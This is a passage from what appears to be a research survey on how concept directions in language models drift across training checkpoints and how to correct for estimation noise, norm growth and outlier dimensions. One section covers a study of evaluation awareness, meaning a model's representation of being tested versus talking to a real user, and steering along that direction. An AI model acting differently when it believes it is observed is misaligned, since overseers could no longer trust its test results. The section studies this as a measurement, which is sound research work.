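In one of two controls, Xu and colleagues trained a dictionary from scratch on the final checkpoint, and it reconstructed the activations about as well as the one from SAE-Track. This shows that the reused dictionaries reconstruct activations well enough, but two dictionaries that do so equally well can have different directions.

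For the other control, they reversed the order, working from the final checkpoint back to the first, and the features aligned in much the same way. This is good evidence against their concern that early features might use up the dictionary's capacity and leave no room for later ones. But each dictionary still started from the one for the neighbouring checkpoint. If this reuse keeps directions too close to their starting values, it would make neighbouring checkpoints look too similar in both orders.

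Two further tests would address this more directly. One is to keep training a dictionary on a single checkpoint for another 15 million tokens and measure how far its directions move, to estimate how much drift comes from dictionary training alone. The other is to train dictionaries from scratch at several checkpoints, match features that respond to the same tokens, and compare their directions.

### Following a feature with a crosscoder

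A crosscoder avoids the chain of dictionaries by training on all the chosen checkpoints at once. Bayazit and colleagues (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, and Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, apply crosscoders to pretraining. The same token goes through every checkpoint, and the crosscoder combines the resulting activations to compute one strength fᵢ for each feature. It then uses these strengths to reconstruct the activation at each checkpoint t:

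x̂_t = b_t + Σ fᵢ wᵢ,t

Each feature i has one strength fᵢ shared by all checkpoints and a separate direction wᵢ,t for each checkpoint t. Feature 200, for example, has a direction at every checkpoint, so it doesn't need to be matched between checkpoints. The cosine between wᵢ,s and wᵢ,t measures feature i's drift between checkpoints s and t.

If a feature does not exist yet at some checkpoint, its vector should shrink toward zero because it doesn't help the reconstruction. The direction of such a short vector is mostly noise. Researchers need to check the vector's length before interpreting its cosine, or a feature that has just appeared will seem to have turned sharply.

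Sharing fᵢ also restricts a crosscoder to features that respond to the same tokens throughout training. If a feature gradually starts responding to different tokens, the crosscoder may split it into an early feature and a late one, and neither will show the change as drift. A crosscoder is therefore better suited to measuring how the direction for a fixed meaning moves. SAE-Track can also show the meaning changing, because its features keep their numbers even if their meanings shift.

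### Smaller movements after pretraining

Directions can be extremely stable in the later stages of post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studies whether models represent the difference between a test and a normal conversation. It reuses 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues that differ only in whether the model is told it is being tested. For example, one prompt says "You are talking to a real user" and the other says "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The direction is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt, taken at the last token.

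One study compared four stages of the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models: the base model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), and Think (a version trained to reason before answering). The cosine between concept directions from any two of the three post-trained stages was at least 0.998. Their cosines with the base model's directions were only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one.

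This fits the harmfulness results, where the largest shift also came at SFT and the directions changed little afterwards. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, which makes the pattern more convincing. However, some of the shift could come from the prompt format. Heidari and colleagues read the activation at the end of a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Fine-tuning teaches a model what these markers mean, so the activation there may change a lot for reasons that have little to do with evaluation awareness. Reading both models' activations at an ordinary word inside the prompt would help separate the two effects.

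A direction can stay stable while its effect on behaviour changes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, steering along the evaluation-awareness direction had a stronger effect at each successive training stage, even though the direction barely moved after SFT. The later parts of the network, which use the direction, may have changed instead.

*Capsule Lens* also reports small movements during reinforcement learning. Its 200-step experiment used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to answer questions about images. At the last layer, the average cosine distance from the starting direction reached about 0.026, while directions in earlier layers hardly moved. In another experiment, 750 steps of GRPO, a related algorithm, on maths problems barely moved the directions of 18 mathematical concepts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pretraining the image model CLIP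 from scratch turned its directions far more.

| Study | Directions | Checkpoints compared | Cosine | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Personas, OLMo-3-7B | 0.22% of pretraining and its end | about 0.3 | 73° |
| Heidari and colleagues | Evaluation awareness, Olmo 3 7B | Base and post-trained | 0.72 | 44° |
| Heidari and colleagues | Evaluation awareness, Olmo 3 32B | Base and post-trained | 0.83 | 34° |
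| Heidari and colleagues | Evaluation awareness, both sizes | Any two post-trained stages | at least 0.998 | under 4° |
| *Capsule Lens* | Visual concepts, Qwen2-VL, last layer | Before and after 200 PPO steps | about 0.974 | 13° |
| *Capsule Lens* | Maths concepts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Before and after 750 GRPO steps | above 0.99999 | about 0.2° |
| *Capsule Lens* | Visual concepts, CLIP, last block tracked | Epoch 10 and end of pretraining | 0.13 to 0.35 | 70° to 83° |

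These angles are not directly comparable, most obviously because a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning involve a tiny fraction of the training in a pretraining run. The PPO experiment also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen.

*Capsule Lens* also uses a different estimator. Its direction is the average direction of the positive examples, with no negative examples subtracted, so it includes anything that all activations have in common. Suppose this common part is six times as long as the concept-specific part and perpendicular to it. If the specific part turns by 90 degrees while staying perpendicular to the common part, the cosine between the old and new averages is 36/37, or about 0.973, which is almost the same as the PPO result. A difference in means would remove the common part and show the full 90-degree turn. The small drift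 in *Capsule Lens* may therefore mean that the concepts hardly moved, or that a large common part hid their movement.

Cosines between average directions also don't measure how widely a concept's activations spread around their average. During the GRPO run, the activations for "minute" drew closer together at the last layer tracked, while their average direction barely moved. The largest cosine distance between any example and the average direction fell from 0.711 to 0.594. This measure depends only on the most distant example, so it may exaggerate how much the group as a whole tightened.

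## How much of the apparent drift is estimation error?

Estimating directions from a limited set of examples introduces random error, which makes two directions look less similar than they are. Some of the apparent drift in any study may therefore come from this error. Estimating the direction separately from each half of the examples shows how large the random error is. More data won't remove other errors, such as those that arise when a direction follows particular words instead of the concept.

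### How noise lowers a cosine

Write each estimated direction as the true direction plus an error:

v̂_s = v_s + e_s and v̂_t = v_t + e_t

Suppose the concept has not moved, so that v_s and v_t are the same vector v. If the two errors are independent and spread over many dimensions, they are nearly at right angles to v and to each other. They then add almost nothing to the dot product of the two estimates, but they make both estimates longer. The expected cosine is therefore about

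‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + ‖e‖²)

where ‖e‖² is the average squared length of an error. If the errors are as long as v, the cosine is 0.5, and a direction that never moved seems to have turned by 60 degrees.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) calculates the estimation error e for a difference in means. If activations within each class have the same standard deviation σ along all d dimensions, and each class has n examples, ‖e‖² averages 2dσ²/n. With d = 4,096 and n = 256, two independent estimates of the same direction have an expected cosine of 0.97 when the class means are 30σ apart, 0.76 at 10σ, and 0.22 at 3σ.

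For some concepts, the class means are very far apart. Varshney compared 256 harmful requests with 256 ordinary ones in a small Qwen model. Directions estimated from separate halves of the data had cosines of 0.978 to 0.994, depending on the layer. Maruyama and Pace used a similar contrast with 1,000 prompts per category. If OLMo 3 separates the classes about as well, random error explains almost none of the drift they found, though estimates from the untrained and earliest checkpoints could be noisier.

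### Correcting for the noise

To measure the noise at one checkpoint, split the examples randomly into two halves, compute a direction from each, and take the cosine between them. This is the split-half reliability, ρ. A half-sample estimate has twice the squared error of a full-sample one, so

ρ = ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + 2‖e‖²)

Solving for ‖e‖² gives the reliability of the full-sample estimate:

r² = ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + ‖e‖²) = 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

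This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910 to predict how lengthening a test changes its reliability. The square root of its result, r, is roughly the cosine between the full-sample estimate and the true direction. Noise at the two checkpoints multiplies the true cosine by r_s and r_t, so we correct the observed cosine by dividing it by r_s·r_t. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same two steps to correct correlations between models.

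For example, suppose the "evil" directions at two checkpoints have an observed cosine of 0.60, and the split-half reliability is 0.70 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.90 at the later one. Then r_s² = 1.4/1.7 ≈ 0.82 and r_t² = 1.8/1.9 ≈ 0.95, so r_s·r_t is about 0.88. The corrected cosine is 0.60/0.88, or about 0.68. The correction reduces the angle between the directions from 53° to 47°, so most of the apparent drift is real.

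If the direction hadn't moved, noise alone would have given a cosine of 0.88, an angle of 28 degrees. In a high-dimensional space, the errors are mostly at right angles to the real movement, so subtracting 28 degrees from the measured 53 doesn't give the true drift.

The correction depends on several assumptions. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), which covers the same method for brain recordings, describes the basic model as a fixed signal plus independent noise of constant variance. It doesn't recommend any single split, because the standard procedure averages over many. For directions, the errors at the two checkpoints must also be independent of each other and spread over many dimensions. If a few dimensions hold most of the noise, one observed cosine can be far from its expected value, and dividing it by r_s·r_t won't correct that error.

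The two halves must also be independent. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, computed sentiment directions from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages, with four pairs on each topic, and kept each topic's pairs in the same half. Otherwise, the directions from the two halves would agree partly because the halves shared topics.

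Correction becomes risky when reliability is low. In four models, Said and colleagues found split-half cosines of 0.74 to 0.87 for English and 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa, but only 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. If the split-half cosine ρ is 0.10 at both checkpoints, r_s·r_t is about 0.18, and an error of 0.05 in the observed cosine becomes an error of 0.27 in the corrected one. The corrected cosine can exceed 1, which *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) treats as a sign that the assumptions have failed.

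A probe's accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. In the least reliable Yoruba case, where ρ was 0.10, a probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of new messages correctly, clearly better than chance.

### Using the same examples twice

Running the same texts through both checkpoints is usually good practice, but the estimation errors in the two directions are then no longer independent. If the harmful prompts include too many about weapons, both directions will lean toward weapons. The errors then add to the dot product as well as to the lengths, and the cosine rises. If the two checkpoints are identical, the cosine is exactly 1 even if both vectors are mostly noise.

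In Varshney's study of quantization (storing a model's weights at lower precision), the refusal directions of the original model and an 8-bit copy had a cosine of 0.9999 when both were computed from the same 89 harmful and 89 harmless prompts. Within the 8-bit copy, directions computed from separate halves of those prompts had a cosine of only 0.983. By the Spearman–Brown formula, directions from two independent sets of the full size would have a cosine of about 0.991, so the 0.9999 was only possible because the prompts were the same.

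For a 4-bit copy, the cosine was 0.965, about three standard deviations below the copy's own split-half value of 0.980. Here the direction had moved, since sharing prompts would normally raise the cosine. Varshney recommends measuring the split-half value inside the changed model, because the change may have made its estimates noisier. Each checkpoint needs its own ρ for the same reason.

The correction also fails when the two estimates share errors. Said and colleagues had a model translate Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, then compared the directions from the originals with those from the back-translations. All fifteen cosines were higher than the correction allows for two independent estimates of one direction. In one Yoruba comparison, the cosine was 0.52 and the allowed maximum was 0.29, so the corrected cosine would be 1.8, which is impossible.

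A simple test for shared error is to compute v_s from one half of the examples and v_t from the other. Both directions come from half-samples, so the correction divides by √(ρ_s·ρ_t), without the Spearman–Brown step. If directions from the same half are clearly more similar across checkpoints than directions from opposite halves, shared error is raising the cosine. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found that matching the sentences raised agreement between two separately trained models by 0.035 (standard error 0.016), though it compared matrices that describe many concepts rather than single directions. The effect could well be larger between neighbouring checkpoints, which respond more similarly to individual sentences.

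Correcting for shared error matters for claims about the concept in general, beyond the texts in the sample. Someone who has saved a vector for monitoring may only want to know how far it would move if they recomputed it from the same texts, and the uncorrected cosine measures this exactly.

### How many examples are enough?

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly difference-in-means vectors settle as the sample grows. For each of 36 datasets about AI assistants' behaviour and personality, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, then compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity between the subset and reference vectors was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

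These cosines are higher than they would be between two checkpoints measured on separate pairs, because each subset comes from the same 500 pairs as its reference and shares some of its error. Under the noise model above, a dataset with a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.76 between two independent samples of 100. A dataset with a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs would have one of about 0.86 between two independent samples of 150. A study that used 100 new pairs at each checkpoint could therefore report a rotation of 40 degrees for a direction that had not changed.

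Estimation error matters for the persona vectors, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed from about 100 generated texts per persona, excluding those that failed their filter. At the end of pretraining, 72% of the "evil" pairs passed, and earlier checkpoints generally had lower pass rates, so the early vectors are probably noisier. Noise that shrinks over a run makes the cosine with the final vector rise even if the true direction is constant, just as it would rise if the direction were converging.

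Noise is unlikely to explain most of that rise, though. If r is 0.95 for the final vector, noise alone could produce the observed cosine of about 0.3 only if r were about 0.32 for the earliest vector, which means a split-half reliability of 0.05. A vector that noisy would have a cosine of at most 0.32 with the neighbouring checkpoint's vector, and neighbouring vectors were much more similar than that. Measuring split-half reliability at each checkpoint would show how much drift remains after correcting for noise.

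### Difference in means or probe weights?

Probe weights also depend on the covariance of the activations, so their direction can change even when the class means stay fixed. Take two uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance and a difference in means of (1, 1). A linear discriminant probe also has weights along (1, 1). If training quadruples the variance of the first dimension within each class without moving either mean, the weights become proportional to (1/4, 1). The probe has turned by 31 degrees because it now gives less weight to the noisier dimension.

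Probe weights also tend to be noisier than difference-in-means directions. With fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors separate the training examples perfectly. The choice among them depends on regularization, a penalty on large weights whose effect changes as activations grow during training. Said and colleagues compared the two estimators on the same halves of the same data, and difference in means was more reproducible in all 23 comparisons. For English, with last-token activations, split-half cosines were 0.74 to 0.88 for difference in means and 0.40 to 0.68 for logistic regression probes. The comparison is somewhat biased towards difference in means because they had picked layers where that estimator was reliable.

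If both estimators show the same drift, a change in covariance alone can't explain it. They did in the small Qwen model that Nabi compared before and after reinforcement learning, using the same 400 examples at all 28 layers. The average cosine between the directions before and after training was 0.453 for difference in means and 0.445 for probe weights. Both were lowest in the middle layers, at about 0.17. Within the base model, the two estimators' directions had an average cosine of 0.85, so they were far more similar to each other than either was to its counterpart after training.

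At the last layer, the two models' activations for the same input also differed a lot, with an average cosine of only 0.49. This measure uses no labels, so the drift can't come only from how either estimator treats labels. Random error probably isn't the main cause either, because the examples were the same for both models and shared errors would raise the cosine.

The cause of the movement is less clear. In *Capsule Lens*, 750 steps of GRPO barely moved the directions, although that study didn't subtract negative examples. Nabi downloaded the GRPO checkpoint instead of training it, so the two models may differ by more than one controlled run of reinforcement learning.

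### Errors that more data does not fix

A direction can be highly reproducible and still represent the wrong thing. Said and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens in AfroLlama, a model for African languages, and chose the layer with the highest split-half cosine for Yoruba sentiment. This was layer 2, with a cosine of 0.94, but the "sentiment" direction there had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. More messages would only have made the estimate of length more precise. The researchers therefore excluded layers where the overlap with length was 0.15 or more.

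The wording of the prompts also matters. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt, and the cosine similarities between types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. For most datasets, some types that included instructions needed only 10 pairs to reach a cosine similarity of 0.95 with their own 500-pair reference vector. Each type can converge quickly on its own direction, so fast convergence is not evidence that the direction is correct.

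Each OLMo-3 checkpoint wrote its own stories. More of them would reduce the noise in an "evil" vector, but the vector would still represent evil as that checkpoint writes it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the texts for "sycophantic" also changed, becoming less indirect over OLMo-3's pretraining, though not over Apertus's. Split-half reliability can't detect such a change because both halves come from the same checkpoint.

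To separate the two effects, one could run the stories from both checkpoints through both models, which gives four directions. Comparing the two models on the same stories shows how much the representation moved, and comparing the two sets of stories in the same model shows how much the change of text matters. However, an early model may not process a late model's stories well.

### Directions that follow words

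In the harmfulness study, the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of around 0.9 even in the untrained model. An untrained model has no learned representation of harm, but it gives each token its own random vector. If words such as "steal" are common in the harmful prompts and rare in the harmless ones, the class means will differ, and a linear direction can separate the two sets.

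Maruyama and Pace tested this by having a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. At early checkpoints, the AUROC of some categories fell to about 0.6 to 0.8. The AUROCs for violence and privacy stayed near their original values even in the untrained model, so other cues must have survived the rewriting.

Sentence structure seems to be one of them. Maruyama and Pace also used test sets in which the harmless prompts were edited copies of the harmful ones, with the same structure but benign content. The untrained model scored near chance on these. When the harmless copies were also paraphrased, which changed their structure, unexpectedly high scores returned early in training.

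As another control, they assigned the training labels at random, recomputed the direction and tested it against the true labels. The average AUROC over 20 repetitions was 0.512, almost exactly chance. This is good evidence that the method doesn't produce separation when the training labels are uninformative, but it doesn't rule out word cues, because random labels also destroy the link between words and labels. The scores varied much more at late checkpoints, where a small accidental imbalance in the labels can line up with a strong direction in the activations, so a single random-label run could be misleading there.

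Wording can also confound the drift results. Some of the similarity between harm categories was visible before any training, which suggests that shared vocabulary or sentence structure produced part of it. A direction that mostly reflects wording could have a split-half reliability near 1 at every checkpoint, and its drift would then show how the model's representation of those words changed. Maruyama and Pace used rewritten prompts only for testing, but computing the direction itself from harmful and harmless prompts with matched vocabulary and structure would give a better estimate of how the concept moved.

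## How should changes in activation norm be handled?

Activations grow and shrink over a training run, and depending on the metric, this can look like drift in a concept direction or hide real drift. Part of the change comes from weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) continued training a model from near the point where its typical activation size peaked. The activations kept growing without weight decay, but with it they shrank by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate fell on a schedule.

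In most transformers, uniform growth in the activations barely changes what the next block computes, because a normalization layer first divides each activation by its own size. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a design in which each block instead reads the residual stream without normalizing it and normalizes only its own output. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports the same design for OLMo 3. In these models, doubling the stream can change what a block's nonlinear layers compute. The persona-vector and harmfulness studies both used OLMo 3, so the norm changes they found may have affected the model's behaviour as well as the measurements.

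### What a norm change affects

If every activation doubles, a difference in means of (3, 4) becomes (6, 8). The cosine between the two vectors is 1, but the Euclidean distance between them is 5, the length of the original vector. The error left after Procrustes alignment also changes, because a rotation can't change the scale of the activations. If every activation halves with no other change, the best rotation of X_s is still twice as large as X_t, and its explained variance is 0, the same as predicting the mean. Scaling both matrices to the same norm before alignment fixes this.

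Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the difference in means, but it does change the angles between activations. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine similarity of 0.96, though their difference is still (1, −1). A similarity score computed from uncentered activations can therefore rise even though the inputs are no harder to tell apart.

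### Steering doses and direction lengths

A steering vector of length 10 is half as long as an activation of length 20, but only an eighth as long as one of length 80. Because activation norms in OLMo-3 vary so much, especially at early checkpoints, Moskvoretskii and colleagues steer with

h ← h + c · μ_l · v / ‖v‖

where h is the residual stream at layer l, v is the persona vector and μ_l is the mean activation norm at that layer in the model being steered, measured at the last token of the prompts. The original length of v cancels out, so vectors from early and late checkpoints get the same dose, c.

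The same dose can still have different effects at different checkpoints. In Apertus, a dose of 0.5 along "evil" made the earliest checkpoints incoherent, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 after that. If steering suddenly works better at that point, the larger dose may be the reason. The norm may also be a poor basis for setting the dose when a few coordinates make up most of it. If one coordinate is 100 and all the others together have a length of 10, the norm is about 100, so a dose of 0.5 has a length of about 50, five times that of the other coordinates combined.

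Maruyama and Pace found that the lengths of their harmfulness directions in OLMo 3 rose early in pretraining, then shrank fairly steadily, and became much more stable by around step 100,000 to 200,000. The mean activation for harmless prompts also spiked early and then shrank, so the shorter harmfulness directions are not good evidence that the model came to represent harm more weakly. The variance of the examples around their class means also fell by several orders of magnitude, and how well a direction separates the classes depends on its length relative to that spread.

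Length alone doesn't explain why the earliest directions steered the Instruct model so badly. Maruyama and Pace suspected that the vectors were too long, but scaling them to the norm of the residual stream didn't make them reliable.

### Centering and dividing by the norm

Normalizing the activations before comparing checkpoints can remove some of these effects. The table lists the options roughly from weakest to strongest, except the last, which also uses the model's weights. Here μ is the mean activation, r is a typical activation norm, σⱼ is the standard deviation of dimension j, Σ is the covariance matrix, and γ holds the learned gains of the next normalization layer.

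| Normalization | Activation becomes | Real change it erases if each checkpoint uses its own values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centering | x − μ | A shift shared by all activations |
| Dividing by the norm | x / r | Overall growth or shrinkage |
| Standardizing | (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ | Growth or shrinkage of single dimensions |
| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ) | Any stretch or shear |
| Folding in the gain | γ ⊙ x / rms(x), multiplied entry by entry | Changes that the next normalization layer cancels |

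All checkpoints can instead share one set of values, such as the final checkpoint's. This keeps the changes in the table visible. For standardizing and whitening, it also affects how much each dimension counts towards the cosine.

Centering doesn't change a difference in means, but it can affect probes. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, trained probes on uncentered activations. Accuracy was nearly perfect in a Llama and a Qwen model, but in Gemma-2-9B it was 50% for 25 of the 27 concepts. They think the likely cause is an interaction between the uncentered inputs and Gemma's normalization. But with a frozen probe and a fixed threshold, centering each checkpoint separately would hide the kind of shift that caused the false alarms in Shire and Kim's experiment.

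Dividing all of a checkpoint's activations by one number leaves every angle unchanged, so it is unnecessary for raw cosines. It is useful for Euclidean distances, Procrustes error and crosscoders. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) scales activations by their median norm so that both models contribute equally. The median is safer than the root mean square, which a few extreme tokens can dominate. For example, Delisle and Tan found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that one direction at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B held 99.7% of the variance, but only 2.9% after they removed the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms.

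Dividing each token's activation by its own norm can change or remove the concept direction. If positive examples have the activation (2, 2) and negative ones (1, 1), the difference in means is (1, 1). Scaling each activation to length 1 makes the two classes identical, so the direction disappears.

### How outlier dimensions hide or fake drift

One large dimension can keep the cosine between two concept directions close to 1 even when the other dimensions change completely. Suppose a direction moves from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. Dividing the first dimension by 10 gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.5. Dropping that dimension gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.

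Growth that is uneven across dimensions can also create apparent drift. If a concept direction changes from (1, 1) to (10, 1), the cosine between the two is 0.77, an angle of 39 degrees, although only the scale of one dimension changed. If the standard deviation of that dimension also grew tenfold, standardizing each checkpoint's activations with their own mean and standard deviation would bring the cosine back to 1.

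Real models can have outliers at least this extreme. In the final layer of XLNet, an older language model, *All Bark and No Bite* reports one dimension with a mean of 180, while the others average about −0.08. In two late layers of that model, a single dimension contributed over 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. Yet setting other dimensions to zero affected the model's predictions more than zeroing the ones that dominated the cosine.

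In newer models, the most extreme values are massive activations, which are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that they appear in only a few dimensions and only in intermediate layers, where researchers often compute concept directions. They develop during training, and *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) finds that the ratio of the largest activation to the median often peaks early and then falls. However, McClendon and colleagues point out that this ratio can rise while the largest activation is shrinking, if the median shrinks faster. Reporting the largest and median activations separately would avoid this ambiguity.

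The set of affected dimensions becomes stable early in a training run. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the three largest dimensions at the end of training had been the three largest since about step 4,000 of 143,000. Researchers can therefore drop the same dimensions at every later checkpoint and see how much the cosine changes. The affected dimensions differ between training runs, so each run needs its own list.

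A massive activation that is the same for every input cancels in a difference in means, but it may not cancel if activations are first averaged over tokens. Suppose one dimension is 1,000 at the first token and zero everywhere else. If the positive examples have 10 tokens and the negative examples have 12, its averages are 100 and about 83, so the concept direction gets a component of about 17 that represents only length. Leaving out the first token solves this in some models. Delisle and Tan found that it lowered the share of variance along the largest principal component from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

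### Distorted dictionaries

Massive activations also distort the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the largest component. The first figure was so high because nearly all the variance lay along one direction. Procrustes error has the same weakness because it also sums squared errors.

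In the same study, Delisle and Tan found a related problem with crosscoders trained on two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, step 71,000 and the final one. When they retrained the crosscoder from a different random start, only 2.7% of the 50 features most important for reconstruction reappeared. Scaling each checkpoint's output separately didn't help (2.0%), but removing the largest component from both checkpoints raised the figure to 93%. Each crosscoder had represented that component with a different combination of features. Dividing by a norm can't fix this, because it scales the largest component and everything else by the same factor.

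Across the whole dictionary, the share of features that reappeared was about 70% before the removal and 66% after it. The distortion therefore mostly affects the features that rank highest in importance. A study that tracks the typical feature, as Xu and colleagues did in Pythia, is probably less affected than one that selects the top 50.

### Standardizing and whitening

Standardizing limits the influence of outlier dimensions without dropping them. *All Bark and No Bite* found that it made the cosine between words agree better with human judgments of their similarity. But standardizing can erase growth in the concept itself. Suppose a dimension has the value +m in the half of the examples with the concept and −m in the other half. The difference in means is 2m and the standard deviation is m, so the standardized difference is 2 however large m becomes. Computing the standard deviations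 from neutral text largely avoids this.

Whitening also removes the correlations between dimensions. If training has applied any invertible linear map to the activations, and we whiten each checkpoint with its own mean and covariance, the whitened activations at the two checkpoints differ only by a rotation. Whitening each checkpoint separately therefore removes the shear that moves "evil" toward "impolite". Using one covariance for both checkpoints would preserve that movement.

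Some versions of whitening also introduce a rotation. They express each activation in terms of principal components, whose order and signs can differ between checkpoints, so a raw cosine between whitened vectors from two checkpoints is meaningless. The version in the table, which uses the symmetric matrix Σ^(−1/2), rotates the result back to the original axes, though some rotation can remain if the covariances differ.

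Whitening amplifies noise too. If Σ is the covariance within each class, every whitened dimension has a standard deviation of 1 and contributes equally to the estimation error. With 4,096 dimensions and 256 examples per class, Varshney's formula gives the error in a difference in means a squared length of about 32, so the class means must be more than 5.7 standard deviations apart for the true difference to be longer than its error. Split-half reliability needs to be measured again after whitening, because the value for the original activations no longer applies.

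With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so researchers add a small constant to each variance. Delisle and Tan set this constant to one ten-thousandth of the largest variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where one component holds about 99.9% of the total variance, that is hundreds of times the average variance of the other components. Whitening then mainly shrinks the largest component and leaves most of the others at their original relative sizes. This may be why whitening reduced the error outside that component by 39%, about as much as removing the component did (38%).

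### Folding in the gain

Standardizing and whitening rescale activations using statistics of the data, but the model also applies its own weight to each dimension. Most recent models do this with RMSNorm, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as γ ⊙ x / rms(x), where γ is the learned gain and rms(x) is the root mean square of the activation's entries. If training triples one dimension and cuts its gain to a third, the next block gets almost the same input as before. Multiplying the concept direction by γ, entry by entry, removes this kind of change while keeping any growth that reaches the next block.

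Each checkpoint should use its own gains here, since they are part of that checkpoint's computation. Attention and the MLP (the other main part of a transformer layer) usually have separate gains, so one direction can have two different cosines at the same layer.

OLMo 2 and 3 apply the normalization gain after each block instead of before it, so the gain needs to be folded in when measuring what a block writes to the residual stream, but not when measuring what it reads. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* splits the output of OLMo-3's attention layers into contributions from individual heads. The reconstructed output was 3.05 times its actual size without the normalization, and 0.9999 times with it folded in.

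### Why a regularized probe can turn when norms grow

L2 regularization penalizes the squared length of a probe's weight vector. If every activation grows by a factor of a, the probe can give the same scores with weights a times smaller, and the penalty falls by a factor of a². With a fixed penalty coefficient, regularization therefore weakens as activations grow, which can change the probe's direction even if only the scale of the activations has changed.

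For a linear discriminant probe with penalty λ, the weights are

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ is the covariance within each class and I is the identity matrix. Take two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 4 and 1, a difference in means of (1, 1) and λ = 100. The weights are proportional to (1/104, 1/101), almost the same direction as the difference in means. If all activations grow tenfold, the variances become 400 and 100, and the weights are proportional to (1/500, 1/200). The probe has turned by 22 degrees, while the difference in means still points along (1, 1).

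Acharya and colleagues note that L2 regularization biases probes toward high-variance directions. As activation norms grow, this bias weakens and the probe turns away from those directions. If norms then shrink, the probe turns back, so a rise and fall in norm could look like a concept moving away and returning. Scaling every checkpoint to the same typical norm before fitting prevents this, as does multiplying the regularization strength λ by the square of the norm. Choosing λ separately at each checkpoint by cross-validation doesn't reliably prevent it, because the best value can change for other reasons.

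### The causal inner product

The normalizations so far rely mostly on the activations to decide how much each dimension should count. Park and colleagues proposed using the model's output matrix instead. This matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary, and the product of a row with the final activation gives that token's logit, its score as the next token. Their causal inner product between two directions a and b in the space of these rows is

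⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ_U⁻¹ b

where Σ_U is the covariance of the rows. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, this is the ordinary inner product after whitening the rows. The aim is to put concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman.

Concept directions come from activations rather than rows of the output matrix, so they need to be converted first. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes the mapping between the two spaces, which takes an activation direction v to the row direction Σ_U v. The inner product of v_s and v_t then becomes v_sᵀ Σ_U v_t, and the resulting cosine is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the logit changes that the two directions would cause.

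Acharya and colleagues instead apply the whitening matrix Σ_U^(−1/2) directly to activation directions, which emphasizes the dimensions that affect the logits least. The choice could matter a lot, because concept directions in the 17 models they studied lay further toward those dimensions than random vectors did. They also tested whether this whitening helps Procrustes alignment transfer concepts between languages. It beat plain Procrustes in 50.3% of cases, while a version with the same variances along random directions beat plain Procrustes in 51.0%. This is evidence against any special benefit from the output matrix's geometry, at least for transfer between languages.

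Training also changes the output matrix, which is a further drawback when measuring drift. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that Pythia's output matrix reorganizes between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. In one example, they gave Pythia-1B the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000. With the output matrix from that step, the model favoured "is", but with the final matrix, the same activation favoured the correct "are". Changes in the output matrix can also change the causal cosine between two fixed directions, even when the activations stay the same.

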